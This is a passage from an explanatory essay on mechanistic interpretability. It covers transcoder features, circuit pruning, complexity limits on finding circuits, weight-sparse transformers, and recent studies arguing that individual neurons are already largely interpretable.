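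In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This evidence is damaging because a good dictionary of a model's concepts should presumably include one as important as harmful intent, although a method can be poor at detection and still help explain a model.

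### A large dictionary with few entries in use

Researchers can use a large transcoder without understanding all of it, just as people can use a dictionary without memorising it. Ameisen and colleagues consider sparse activity the key to their method. On average, 235 of the 30 million features for Haiku were active for each token, or about one in 128,000. A researcher explaining one answer can ignore the inactive features.

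The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. For one prompt about an acronym, they report how much of the graph remained at different levels of pruning. Completeness here is roughly the share of influence in the graph that comes from nodes they could interpret, with the removed nodes counted as errors.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
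| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is a small example of Chirimuuta's trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. A graph with 27 nodes is fairly easy to read, but it leaves out much of what produced the answer.

The reply works less well for understanding the model as a whole, because features that explain one prompt may not appear in the explanation of the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary makes the network's general rules harder to see, even though it copies the network better.

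Researchers can also look at the connections between features without choosing a prompt. Many of the strongest connections are irrelevant because they link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filtered these out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time. But this weighting misses cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive. In Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer.

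The researchers had more success when they studied only the addition of numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together these produced 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

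The features for all 10,000 such sums had mostly readable connections, so a general account of one narrow skill is possible, though long. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in these sums. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of Haiku's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

This matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee that a model will never do something dangerous. A local explanation can show why the model gave a particular answer, but the guarantee has to cover prompts nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their method found no problem, this would be only modest evidence of safety.

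### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, tested mathematically whether full access to a network makes it easy to find the parts responsible for a behaviour, as researchers often hope. They defined a circuit as a subset of a network's units together with the connections between them. They asked whether a given network contains a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network for a particular input. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one.

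Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. One of these asks whether a group of people contains k who all know each other. The proof turns any such question into a neural network with one unit for each person, one for each acquaintance and two more. The network contains a sufficient circuit of

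k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units exactly when the group contains k people who all know each other. For k = 3, that is a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units. A fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also be a fast way to answer the question about people.

Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is NP-hard too. Limiting the search to small circuits doesn't make either problem tractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that even approximate answers can be infeasible to find.

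These are worst-case results, so they show that no fast method will work on every network. The networks in the proof encode puzzles about groups of people, and networks trained on text may be much easier. Similarly, finding the best possible parameters for a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually finds good ones.

Researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit. Cowley and colleagues explained their dot detector by switching off filters, without proving that they had found the smallest sufficient set. But such shortcuts are not guaranteed in general to find a small circuit when one exists. The smallest circuit would also not necessarily be easy to understand, since a circuit of eight units could still do something obscure.

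### Training a network to be readable

One way to avoid a larger replacement is to make the language model itself easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers while forcing most connection strengths to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. Then, for each simple task they chose, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't need.

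One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, some units detect the opening mark and record whether it is single or double. Attention then carries that information to the end of the quoted text, where the network produces the matching mark. A person can follow each step without a second network to explain it.

However, networks of the same size became less capable as Gao and colleagues removed more connections. Larger networks combined ability and readability better, so a readable network may need more units than an unreadable one that performs equally well. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, which is tiny for a language model. Studying a readable network mainly helps explain that network, and the researchers made only preliminary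 attempts to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones.

### Returning to single neurons

Other researchers now doubt that the dictionary was needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. They traced circuits of about 100 neurons.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had worked on the early image network behind much of that evidence, and blames its confusing neurons on flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of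 car, rather than combining unrelated things.

Cammarata and colleagues estimate that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Some jobs look unrelated only because a neuron gradually extended its range during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one considers a single job.

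In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a related model with 35 billion parameters. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each.

A second model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage and was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Weak activity remains harder to describe but matters less to the output.

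*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output shows the connection between these topics, since it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

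Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts involved many neurons, and they usually had to change many of these to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons generally represented related concepts.

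Ameisen and colleagues had found raw neurons much less interpretable than transcoder features. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure, because the "John" neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by the text that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, so training a second system still has some advantages.

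Studying neurons doesn't require a larger network and avoids the risk that a replacement works differently from the original, but it can leave more parts to consider. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 active neurons in each layer, or thousands across the whole network. The transcoder for Haiku used an average of 235 features across all layers, though it copied its model less faithfully.

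The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Most neurons could still have one main job, but even if researchers could read every neuron, they would have more to read in a larger model. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the fly network.

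In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing goal of understanding models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and because it increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved. An investigator can use a local explanation of one incident even if nobody ever finds a short account of the whole model, though neither reason shows that a complete account is impossible.
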